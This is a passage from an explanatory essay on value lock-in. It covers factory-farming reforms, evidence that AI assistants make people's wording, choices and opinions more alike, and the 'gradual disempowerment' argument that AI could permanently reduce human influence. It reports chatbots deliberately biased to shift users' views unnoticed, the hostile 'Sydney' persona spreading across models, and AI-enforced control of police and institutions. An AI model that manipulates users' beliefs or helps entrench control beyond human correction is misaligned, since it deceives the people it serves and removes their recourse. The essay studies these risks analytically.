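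If this had happened on a large scale, concern for animals should have fallen as people ate more chicken. But Gallup found that the share of Americans who said animals should have the same rights as people rose from 25 percent in 2008 to 32 percent in 2015, and most of the others wanted animals to have some protection. There are no comparable polls from before the industry grew, so a longer trend is uncertain. The evidence best fits the view that most people kept believing it is wrong to cause animals needless pain, while practice moved away from that value. The legal norm did weaken, because farmers' habits came to determine which kinds of pain counted as needless.

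### Could factory farming become permanent?

Some animal advocates worry that this gap will not close by itself. Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, argued in a 2018 essay that expanding people's moral concern should take priority over work on the risk of extinction from AI. Anthis reasons that if humanity survives but continues to disregard some beings that can suffer, the future could contain suffering on an enormous scale.

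Together with the idea of value lock-in, this concern implies that advocates would need to change minds before powerful people who still treat animals as a means of producing cheap food can use advanced AI to make their values permanent.

The argument depends on how closely factory farming is tied to values. The practice could end without any moral change if companies learned to make meat without animals more cheaply, much as cars replaced working horses for reasons largely unrelated to kindness. Lasting indifference to animals could also lead to new kinds of harm after factory farming ended. Making permanent the values people express in surveys and at the ballot box might help animals, but making permanent the values their purchases seem to reveal would probably hurt them.

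The industry is less than a century old, so it could not have locked in anyone's values in this strong sense. For now, it is more useful to ask whether the industry is locked in as an economic practice, and recent reforms provide some evidence.

### Cage-free eggs and slower-growing chickens

In 1999 the European Union decided to ban barren battery cages, the small wire cages in which most laying hens lived, and gave farmers until 2012 to replace them. The ban still allows "enriched" cages with a nest, a perch and at least 750 square centimetres per hen. The American egg industry's 2008 guidelines allowed as little as 67 square inches (about 430 square centimetres) per hen. In 2021 the European Commission promised that by 2023 it would propose an end to the remaining cages, but it missed that deadline.

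California's Proposition 12, which about 63 percent of voters approved in 2018, requires cage-free housing for hens and more space for breeding pigs and veal calves. It applies to eggs, pork and veal sold in the state even if the animals lived elsewhere, so out-of-state producers cannot undercut Californian farmers with cheaper eggs from caged hens. Pork producers challenged the law, and the US Supreme Court upheld it in 2023.

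Large buyers also changed the market. Campaigners persuaded restaurant and supermarket chains to promise to buy only cage-free eggs, so they had to convince a few hundred companies instead of millions of shoppers. According to government and industry figures, the share of American laying hens that were cage-free rose from less than 10 percent in 2010 to more than 40 percent in 2025. Such a large, rapid change is strong evidence that cages were not locked in, even though they had been standard for decades.

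Reforms can also be reversed. When bird flu drove up egg prices in early 2025, Nevada suspended its cage-free law for 120 days. Even cage-free hens may spend their whole lives in a crowded barn. Cage-free laws also do almost nothing for broilers, which already live uncaged on the floor of a shed. The United States has roughly 300 million laying hens but slaughters more than nine billion chickens a year. For most of those slaughtered birds, the main problem is how fast they grow.

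The Netherlands has partly moved away from fast-growing chickens. Dutch farmers, processors and supermarkets agreed in 2013 to sell only slower-growing chicken, under a plan also called the "Chicken of Tomorrow". The competition authority objected because it estimated that the change would cost shoppers €1.46 a kilogram, while a survey suggested they valued the benefits at only €0.82. The supermarkets then raised their standards separately, and by the end of 2023 almost all the fresh chicken they sold came from slower-growing breeds. Dutch farmers still raise many fast-growing birds for export, restaurants and processed food.

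## AI assistants and the narrowing of language and choice

Factory farming changed how people treat animals without clearly changing their beliefs about animals. AI assistants might affect beliefs more directly, because people use them to put their thoughts into words. These assistants run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text to write new text. More than a billion people have adopted them, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), most often to write, edit or come up with ideas. Each use has a small, immediate purpose, such as finishing an email sooner. Critics worry that together these uses will make people's wording, choices and values more alike. The evidence is much stronger for wording than for values.

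### The feedback loop

A language model learns from text that people wrote. People then adopt some of its wording and suggestions, and developers train later models partly on what those people write. The review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) points out that developers also train new models directly on the output of older ones. An accidental habit in one model could therefore become stronger in the next.

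Glickman and Sharot tested part of this loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). They briefly showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. An image-recognition program that learned from these answers chose "more sad" for 65 percent of sets. New participants then judged each set before seeing the program's answer. Their share of "more sad" answers rose from 51 percent in the first block of trials to 61 percent in the last. The bias did not grow in this way when people learned from other people's answers.

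The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3-point bias added, it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time, because the more common answer was always its best guess. Participants became more accurate when the program was accurate, so the loop does not always make judgement worse. The experiment covered only one turn of the loop, because nobody trained a second program on the new participants' answers.

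### How averaging reduces variety

Suppose five people's writing scores 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 for formality on a scale from 0 to 100. Each year a model learns their average, 50, and each person's style moves a fifth of the way towards it. In the first year, the most casual writer goes from 10 to 18 and the most formal from 90 to 82, so the range falls from 80 to 64. The range shrinks by another fifth each following year.

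Suppose the writers also get fresh input from people and books outside the loop. Each year this input moves each writer back away from the average by a tenth of that writer's original distance from it. The most casual writer now ends the first year at 14 instead of 18.

| Range of styles after | 0 years | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | Many years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | 80 | 64 | 51 | 26 | 9 | 0 |
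| Model and fresh human input | 80 | 72 | 66 | 53 | 44 | 40 |

With fresh input, the range stops shrinking at 40, because the model then removes a fifth of it, or 8, and the fresh input adds 8 back. This works only as long as the input comes from outside the model's influence. If friends and new books also come to share the model's style, they stop restoring the lost range.

The result also depends on whether the writers share a model. If each writer had a personal model that learned only from them, nobody's formality in this example would change. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), a mathematical study of the same loop, likewise finds that a shared model can lead everyone to a single norm, while personal models can preserve differences between writers. If a shared model always wrote at a formality of 70, all five writers would drift towards 70 instead of their own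 average.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that such a loop could entrench false beliefs in a whole population. In their formal model, many people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. Each person repeatedly measures it, with random errors. At every step, the AI system combines everyone's current beliefs and sends out the result, which people then combine with their own measurements. People treat this result as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they reported, so they count the same evidence again and again.

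The outcome depends on two weights. The AI system multiplies the confidence of each person's reported belief by λ₁, and each person multiplies the confidence of the system's estimate by λ₂. A weight of 1 means accepting the other's confidence in full, and 0.1 means counting only a tenth of it. With *n* people, each round trip from the people to the system and back multiplies confidence by *n* × λ₁ × λ₂.

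Suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.09. The factor is 0.81, so the echo of any piece of evidence dies away. If both weights are 0.11, the factor is 1.21 and the echo grows by 21 percent with each round trip. New measurements arrive at a constant rate, so the growing echo soon outweighs them, and they never correct the random errors in the earliest ones. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate eventually reaches the true value if the factor is at most 1, and almost certainly never does if the factor is above 1.

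They think personal assistants would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. But size seems to matter in their own formula. For one person with a private system, the factor is just λ₁ × λ₂, which exceeds 1 only if at least one of the two, person or system, gives the other's confidence more weight than its own.

The proof is less alarming than it may sound because it shows that the estimates will miss the true value but not by how much. People also tend to give each source less weight when there are many, and Qiu and colleagues note that a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. The people in the model never talk to one another or check facts. Because they are estimating something with a right answer, the proof applies to values only by analogy.

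The team next simulated the loop with opinions in place of numbers. They gave 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, differing opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority", which was the same model with access to all their opinions. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one extreme. For example, views on whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier began in two clusters, but after 200 rounds they were near 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the researchers told the copies how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so the simulation may reveal more about how language models follow such instructions than about people.

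To study real behaviour, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a third-party website over about a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety in these subjects fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using the older GPT-3.5. A second test gave the hypothesis more support, as the trend in variety turned downwards on each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. A gradual change in who used the site would not explain a sudden turn on those dates.

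The evidence was weaker when the team followed the most active 1 percent of users individually. Version changes were associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant, and neither was for the main measure. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the drops occurred. A new version may be better at certain tasks, so that people bring it different questions without changing their beliefs. The chat data are therefore an early sign that people may discuss a narrower range of ideas with chatbots, but they do not show that anyone's beliefs have become locked in.

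### Does wording converge?

Speech is a good place to look for a chatbot's influence because nobody can paste its text into a live conversation. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analysed 737,083 hours of unscripted talk from podcasts. It estimated how often people would have used each word without ChatGPT, based on other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44 percent more science and technology episodes than expected. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly.

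In a separate experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two names for a thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 had noticed anything about its vocabulary.

This is strong evidence that chatbots influence how people talk, but it doesn't show that their language has become less varied. Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer. Some of the new habits also faded. By early 2026, "delve" had fallen to 15 percent below its expected level in science and technology podcasts. Newspapers and social media had publicized it as a sign of machine writing, so speakers probably began to avoid it, and newer versions of ChatGPT also used it less. "Boast"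 and "meticulous", which attracted less attention, stayed more common than before.

Studies of writing provide better evidence of narrowing. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced another version from each person's paragraph, notes or numerical rating. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23 percent of the time, and they preferred it to their own 63 percent of the time. About 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing which were AI-assisted. The writers seemed more alike in the AI-assisted paragraphs on 22 of 29 characteristics. For example, AI assistance raised perceived confidence by 18 points out of 100 for people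 whose own writing seemed unconfident, but by only about 3 points for those who already seemed confident.

The shared style may also be closer to how some people already write than to how others do. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports an experiment with 118 Indian and American writers, in which suggestions from an AI model moved the Indians' essays towards Western styles and saved the Americans more effort. Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that readers rated stories as more creative when writers had received ideas from AI, but those stories were also more alike. *Technohybridism* (2026), which reviews that study and similar ones, notes that most of them cover single sessions or limited samples. So there is good evidence that people's writing becomes more alike while they use an assistant, but little evidence that their unassisted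 writing does.

### Do choices converge?

An assistant that books restaurants has more influence over where people eat than one that only describes them. In an informal test by Salon (2025), ChatGPT recommended a flavour from an ice-cream chain 100 times, each time to a supposedly different customer. It chose one of the chain's two most popular flavours 96 times.

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, studied such choices on a larger scale. They used 110,000 real decisions, made up of 110 Facebook pages that each of 1,000 Americans had followed between 2007 and 2012. They formed 50 pairs from 100 of each person's pages. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked one page from each pair, once as a generic agent that knew nothing about the person and once as a personalised agent given a description based partly on the person's other ten pages. Removing invalid answers left about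 42 pairs per person. The researchers compared the agents' picks with random picks from the same pairs.

A second study compared agents with people choosing for themselves. The 348 participants chose films, books and podcasts from lists of 150. This time, the personalised agents worked from a summary of each person's ChatGPT history.

The differences in the table are in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. A choice is distinctive if few other people make it. In the first study, psychological variety means that the pages a person follows attract people with different personalities. The second study measured it by how much the descriptions of the chosen items differed.

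| Comparison | Agent | Distinctiveness | Variety of topics | Psychological variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With random picks from pages people followed | Generic | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.12 |
| | Personalised | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| With people's own choices of films, books and podcasts | Generic | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| | Personalised | +0.74 | About 0 | −0.18 |

The Facebook effects are small, and random picking is an odd standard for human choice, because someone who reliably preferred music to sport would also end up with less variety than random picking would give them. The second study avoids this problem, and in it the generic agent very strongly favoured popular items. The personalised agent chose *less* popular items than people chose for themselves, but it kept each person within a somewhat narrower range. Matz and colleagues also found that agents narrowed choices more when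 they picked one item at a time, as an assistant would if someone asked it for a film every Friday.

Negotiation provides a stronger counterexample. In *Agentic Interactions*, people wrote instructions for AI agents that bought and sold on their behalf. The deals varied at least as much as those people negotiated themselves, and the differences depended heavily on who had written the instructions. Delegating a decision may therefore preserve variety if people tell the agent what they want.

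There is good evidence that generic agents make similar choices for different people, but the evidence for personalised agents is mixed. Neither of Matz's studies tested whether people's own tastes change after an agent has chosen for them for some time. Someone who watches only popular films because an assistant picks them might come to like nothing else, or might get bored and start choosing films themselves again.

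### Do opinions and values converge?

AI can change opinions. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes experiments by Mor Naaman of Cornell University and colleagues, in which people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some received suggestions from an AI model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Their views moved almost half a point towards the model's position on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of its suggestions. The research summary, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, adds that the two experiments had 2,582 participants, that most did not notice the influence, and that warning them about the bias did not reduce its effect.

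Such changes can last at least a short time. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people discussed four moral stories with a chatbot that encouraged either harsher or more lenient judgements. Their judgements moved in the intended direction, and the effect was larger when measured again at least two weeks later. The study calls this a change in core moral values, but a person may judge a lie in a story less harshly because they see more excuse for it, while caring about honesty as much as before.

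These experiments show that chatbots can influence people's views, but not that they make those views converge. The researchers chose each chatbot's bias, and people using chatbots with opposite biases would move apart. Chatbots may also deepen disagreement. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked with chatbots that argued from a political position. Moderate participants seemed easiest to persuade, while some with extreme views became more entrenched when the chatbot disagreed with them.

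A neutral chatbot could introduce new views into a group whose members all agree. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports simulations in which AI influenced groups of similar people more than mixed groups, perhaps because it offered the former a perspective they lacked.

AI-assisted writing may also affect norms by changing what people think others believe. Readers in the study by Röttger and colleagues judged writers' political opinions to be 4.5 points more extreme, out of 100, when AI had helped them write. If much of what people read online has this slant, they may misjudge what their neighbours approve of and adjust what they are willing to say in public. That could change a norm even if nobody's private opinion changed, but the study did not test this. Overall, the evidence that AI is making people's values more alike is weak.

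### Value drift in organisations

Values might also change at work without anyone arguing for the change. Bate and Lloyd, who teach management at the University of Auckland, call this "value drift" in *AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles*, first published by The Conversation. They note that AI now writes many of the texts in which organisations explain themselves, such as policy drafts and performance reviews. They argue that if a tool can instantly produce a professional-sounding reason for anything, people's idea of what counts as a good reason may change.

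One example is a manager who uses AI to write feedback and so avoids a difficult conversation. The feedback reads more smoothly, but it is harder to find the manager's own judgement in it. Another is a sole trader who uses AI to answer customers. Over time, good service may come to mean an instant reply instead of a careful one. In both cases the new practice is helpful and breaks no rule, so nobody has an obvious reason to object.

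Increasing returns could speed up this shift. Each manager who writes feedback with an AI assistant gives others a reason to do the same, because two blunt lines look careless beside a colleague's polished page. The standard for feedback could change this way even while people still make every decision, so value drift is a separate concern from the loss of human influence over institutions.

Bate and Lloyd support their argument with plausible examples but no measurements. Most of what they describe is a change in practices, or in the norm about what a reason should look like. Managers who send smoother feedback may still think that honesty matters. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* provides some evidence of changing standards in science, finding that AI-generated peer reviews already affect the criteria used to judge papers. To detect such changes elsewhere, Bate and Lloyd suggest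 that organisations regularly review AI-assisted decisions in areas such as hiring, and make clear who is responsible for the reasoning.

### AI and lock-in in science

Scientists who use AI may face the same problem as Ithaca's train passengers. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* cites Hao and colleagues, who found that AI raises individual researchers' output and citations three- to fivefold but narrows the range of topics that scientists collectively study. Each researcher gains by working where AI helps most, so some subjects can be neglected without anyone deciding to neglect them.

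Methods could narrow as well as topics. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) argues that science was already path dependent before AI. For example, the mathematician William Clifford developed a unified algebra for geometry in 1878, but universities adopted a less general system that was easier to teach. Students learned it, and reviewers and funders later came to expect it. The physicist David Hestenes revived Clifford's algebra in the 1960s, yet few physics courses include it.

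Mabrok thinks AI could strengthen this kind of lock-in. If it speeds up work with established methods, scientists give up more by trying an unfamiliar one, just as switching becomes harder in Arthur's model when the leading technology's advantage grows. But AI could also help scientists find alternatives. Its training text includes abandoned theories, so it might connect a forgotten method to a current problem when no specialist would have.

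Mabrok correctly adds that an AI system has no career or funding to protect, but a model that learns from scientists' writing may also learn which approaches they dismiss. It is also hard to test Mabrok's claim that better frameworks than the present ones almost certainly exist, because nobody can measure an undeveloped framework.

### What would reverse the narrowing?

Anyone can stop using an assistant without replacing infrastructure or retraining for months. The main obstacle to stopping is that people like what it writes. Most writers told Röttger and colleagues that they did not want AI to make their political opinions seem more extreme. Warning some of them that it tends to do this did not make them edit the text more or choose it less often. The researchers also found a way to select AI drafts that distorted opinions less, but people were less willing to accept those drafts.

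Switching assistants would not help much either. Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek changed readers' impressions in the same direction on nearly every measure, and by almost the same amount on average. But *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that several assistants with different roles could expose writers to more ideas than a single one, though they might also be distracting. In CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, Matz proposes that developers add an "exploration mode" for people who want less predictable recommendations.

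Developers can change a model's habits much faster than millions of users can change their own. After "delve" became notorious, newer GPT models used it less often than people do when editing text. With a single update, a few AI companies can change the style that hundreds of millions of people read, whereas railway companies needed decades to agree on a gauge. Yakura and colleagues warn that these AI companies can also spread a new habit widely, and a company may do so without noticing that its model has the habit.

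## The argument that gradual automation could permanently reduce human influence

Some researchers argue that automation could permanently reduce people's influence over society without anyone intending it, although little about today's machine-written prose looks permanent. The objection that effects fade over time applies to this claim too, because regimes fall and norms weaken.

### How something could last forever

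If a regime has a 10 percent chance of ending in each decade, its chance of surviving twenty decades is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Given enough time, it is certain to end, and a lower chance per decade would only delay this.

Now suppose the regime's chance of ending halves each decade, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5 and so on. These chances add up to 20 percent, so the regime has at most a 20 percent chance of ever ending. Multiplying its chances of surviving each decade, 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, gives it about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever.

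A falling risk is not always enough. In the table's slow decline, the risk is 10 percent in the first decade, 5 percent in the second, about 3.3 percent in the third and 2.5 percent in the fourth.

| Chance of surviving | Risk stays at 10% | Risk declines slowly | Risk halves each decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 decades | 12% | 69% | 81% |
| 100 decades | 0.003% | 59% | 81% |
| 1,000 decades | Almost 0 | 47% | 81% |
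| Forever | 0 | 0 | 81% |

A regime can be permanent only if every threat to it declines quickly. If the threats decline slowly, or even one stays constant, the risks add up without limit and the regime eventually ends. Suppose the risk of revolt halves each decade but the risk of foreign invasion stays at 1 percent per decade. The regime's chance of surviving 1,000 decades is then about 0.004 percent, compared with 81 percent if revolt were the only risk.

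In the Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill describes how this might happen through what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government are very likely to hold power for 10 years. They use that time to make another 20 years very likely, then use those 20 years to secure 40 more. MacAskill gives no figures for the risk, but if each stage had a 10 percent chance of failure, the government would have a 12 percent chance of surviving twenty stages, which would last more than 10 million years in total.

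The process could begin before anyone has the technology to complete it. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may have begun it. Their constitution has helped liberal values last for over 250 years, and those values could last far longer if the country leads in advanced AI and builds them into institutions that AI enforces.

It is hard to tell from history whether regimes become safer with age. Suppose half of all regimes face a constant 20 percent risk of collapse per decade and the other half face a constant 2 percent risk. The average risk starts at 11 percent. After twenty decades, nearly all the fragile regimes have collapsed and the average risk among the survivors is about 2.3 percent, although no regime has become safer. A long-lived regime may have been sturdy from the start, so its age is weak evidence that anyone can reach escape velocity.

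### Mechanisms that could prevent change

MacAskill expects advanced AI to speed up invention so much that several of the usual sources of change could disappear within decades.

| Mechanism | Source of change it would remove |
|---|---|
| Institutions that AI enforces | Officials reinterpret or ignore the rules |
| Very long lives | Powerful people die |
| Designed successors | New generations disagree with their makers |
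| Strong self-modification | People change their own minds |
| Technological maturity, when little is left to invent | New inventions upset the existing order |
| Global concentration of power | Rivals compete with those in charge |
| Strong defence | Outsiders conquer territory |

To preserve a constitution, for example, a government could train an AI system to enforce it and make all police and military robots obey that system. The government would store copies of the system in several places in case of attack. Later versions might drift as they learned, so the government would periodically reload the original to check them. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify how the other's machines would behave. This would require much more reliable control over an AI system's goals than developers have today.

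Most of these mechanisms would lock in values only if someone used them for that purpose. Long life would let a dictator stay in power, but a long-lived ruler could also retire or change their mind. Self-modification would let a believer remove any capacity for doubt, perhaps under social pressure to prove their loyalty. MacAskill thinks people will use such tools because rulers have so often tried to entrench themselves, which may be right but describes planned lock-in.

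Space settlement is one of two mechanisms that could cause lock-in without a plan. MacAskill estimates that the sun's total output over a few minutes or hours could power small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way. If a settled star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever arrives first can keep it indefinitely. Governments might auction these systems or let settlers claim what they reach without considering the distant future, and the first allocation would still shape what followed. Owners could later trade their systems or change their minds, however, so early claims would fix who starts with power more firmly than what those owners value.

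Ordinary preferences about successors could affect values more directly. Parents who could choose their children's dispositions might want children who agree with them about right and wrong, and an AI company wants a model its customers like. The physicist Max Planck thought science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones take their place. If moral progress works similarly, it could stop once each generation designs the next.

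Suppose one child in ten rejects a norm that their parents accept, and passes the rejection on. Support for the norm would halve in about seven generations. If parents could reduce the share of dissenters to one in a thousand, halving would take about 700 generations. Different families would still hold different values, but new values would rarely appear. Parents could avoid this by choosing children who think for themselves, if that is what they want.

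### Bad outcomes that nobody wants

An older argument is that competition can produce lasting results that none of the competitors would choose. In his 2004 paper "The Future of Human Evolution", the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines beings that compete for resources in a world of advanced technology. Those that spend time on art, play or friendship have less time for work and reproduction, so if such activities no longer bring any practical advantage, beings that do without them will multiply faster. The result could be a rich and complex civilisation in which nobody enjoys anything. Bostrom thought preventing this might require a single worldwide authority able to control the direction of evolution.

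The political scientist Allan Dafoe applied similar reasoning to companies and countries, and in 2020 used the phrase "value erosion from competition". A company that cares about privacy may have to give some of it up if a less scrupulous rival gains customers by neglecting it. Competition can erode any value that puts those who hold it at a disadvantage. In *The Precipice*, Ord calls one possible result an undesired dystopia, a world that almost nobody wants but that people cannot coordinate to leave. Ord distinguishes it from a dystopia that a small group enforces and from one that its people mistakenly welcome.

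This is how commuters in Ithaca lost a train that many of them wanted, though they could live well without it. Competition among early farming groups is a closer precedent, because farming could spread even where it left people less healthy. Neither case shows that competition erodes every value. Honesty and trust often help a company or country compete, and laws can stop rivals from gaining by bad behaviour. The values at risk are those that put the people who keep them at a competitive disadvantage and that no shared rule protects.

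### The case for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this reasoning to AI in detail. Their hypothesis is that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. No AI system has to rebel or seek power. The argument has five steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation.
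2. AI will remove much of this dependence.
3. Competition will punish those who refuse to use AI.
4. A loss of influence in one area will cause losses in the others.
5. People will eventually be unable to recover what they have lost.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy and having little say in government. They compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art may be flourishing although they have limited power in the states where they live. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land and energy. They think this could end in human extinction.

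### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' dependence on people matters even more. A government funded by taxes benefits from healthy, educated workers. It cannot treat the population too badly, because its soldiers and police come from that population and may refuse to obey. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, whose governments are funded largely by income such as oil revenue. These governments depend less on their citizens' taxes, and their citizens tend to be less involved in politics.

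This evidence is suggestive but not decisive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, so good institutions can survive a source of income that does not depend on most citizens. Many governments also spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work but vote in large numbers.

Being needed also does not guarantee good treatment. Plantation owners depended completely on the people they enslaved, and poultry companies depend on chickens. Dependence protects people only when they can withhold what the institution needs. The argument's first step is therefore plausible for taxpayers, soldiers and workers who can organise, but it explains less about how institutions treat everyone else.

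### Will AI remove the need for people?

When Kulveit and colleagues wrote their paper, labour had received about 60 percent of US national income for over a century, and household spending made up about 70 percent of the economy. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. But AI could eventually compete with people at almost every mental task. Workers would then lose their wages and, unless governments redistributed income, much of their influence as consumers.

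Rising wages would be consistent with this argument. If each unit of a product requires ten one-hour tasks, 100 people working one hour each can make 10 units. If machines take over five of the tasks at almost no cost, the same people can make 20 units. With one human task left they can make 100, and their pay may rise along with output. Once machines can do the last task cheaply, nobody has a reason to pay a person more than the machine costs. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a trajectory, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages start to collapse even before full automation.

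For now, many companies still need people. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that AI's visible output depends on easily overlooked human review, training and institutional competence. A company that dismisses its junior staff may later have nobody experienced enough to check the AI's work.

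This shows that full replacement would be costly today, but not that people will always be necessary. AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians and scientists had been unable to solve for decades, so it would be unwise to rely on a permanent limit to its abilities. The reasons to expect a continuing human role are stronger in jobs where people want a human or the law requires one.

People might also lose influence while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that workers will first have to compete with teams that combine people and AI assistants. If these teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects their members' values less well, much important work could drift away from what people want before AI does any of it alone.

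### Does competition punish those who refuse?

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) illustrates the pressure to automate with an imaginary hammer company. New robots can make hammers far faster than its workers, and AI agents can run the business side. An owner who keeps the workers out of loyalty may lose customers to a cheaper rival, and then the workers lose their jobs anyway. Managers can face the same problem if a rival's AI makes investment decisions faster than any person can review them.

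Competition could transform an economy even if nobody changed their mind about using AI. Suppose companies that leave most decisions to AI begin with 1 percent of the economy and grow by 10 percent a year, while all others grow by 3 percent. After 70 years each group has half of the economy, and after 140 years the automated companies have 99 percent. If the automated companies grew by only 5 percent a year, they would need about 240 years to reach half. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how large the growth advantage is and whether it lasts. In practice other companies would probably copy the successful ones, which would speed up the change.

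A government can sometimes protect those who abstain from a practice by restricting their competitors too, as California does by applying its cage rules to eggs from other states. The government of a large market could similarly require human approval of loans or medical decisions, whichever company provides the service. Kulveit and colleagues suggest rules of this kind and taxes on AI revenue, but they expect such measures only to delay the loss of human influence. Companies gain more by evading a rule when it sacrifices more value.

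Competition between countries is harder to control because no government has authority over them all. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2026) reports on 26 games in which former officials, business leaders and researchers responded to an imagined economic crisis caused by advanced AI. Players worried that rapid adoption would cause unrest at home and that slowing down would let China gain ground, and they found no easy answer. The games are evidence of what informed people find difficult, but they do not show what governments would do. Countries have agreed to limit some weapons, but an agreement on AI would also have to cover systems with enormous civilian value.

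The third step of the argument is strong where AI brings a large, lasting advantage, as it may in some military decisions. It is weak where customers or laws reward human involvement, which may be true of much of child care.

### Do the losses reinforce one another?

Kulveit and colleagues question whether a healthy part of society could correct the others. They argue that if the state taxed companies that no longer need workers and paid everyone an income, for example, the burden would shift onto the state. Citizens who once supported the government with their taxes would depend on it for money, so it would gain leverage over them and lose a reason to listen to them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

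The argument about culture starts from the fact that ideas have always needed people to carry them. A belief that ruined every community that adopted it would tend to disappear with those communities. If AI systems also create and spread ideas, a harmful one could survive without people. An early, mostly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and newspapers published conversations with it, which became training data for later models, and models from other companies now readily adopt the same character. AI's effects on language and choice might further reduce people's cultural influence, although the evidence that AI changes values is weak.

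These links are plausible, but the outcome depends on their strength. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence, and each point lost in either economic or political influence causes a loss of half a point in the other. The first loss causes 5 points of political loss, which causes 2.5 more points of economic loss, and so on. The total economic loss is only about 13 points. If each loss instead caused another one 10 percent larger, the losses would grow until little influence remained. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that such a loop exists, but nobody has measured its strength.

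### Would people be unable to recover?

People can depend on a technology without losing control of it. They depend on electricity, for example, but can still regulate power companies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore treats gradual delegation as an existential danger only if people permanently lose the means to challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. People can keep those means without supervising every action or understanding every part of the system.

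Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why lost human influence might become harder to recover over time. Companies and students have less reason to invest in a skill they expect AI to replace. Laws might become too complex for people to follow without AI. A state with automated police and soldiers could predict protests and suppress them without relying on anyone who might refuse an order, so people would no longer have revolution as a last resort.

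These reasons make a long-lasting loss of human influence plausible, especially under a government that has automated its security forces. The claim that the loss would be permanent is the least certain part of the argument, because these reasons do not show that the chance of recovery would fall quickly enough. AI-run institutions might fail, fight one another or return power to people. A permanent loss would require something more, such as the enforcement methods that MacAskill describes.

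A permanent loss of human influence would not necessarily be value lock-in, because AI systems and the institutions they run might keep changing, with people having little say in how.

### Would people really stay passive?

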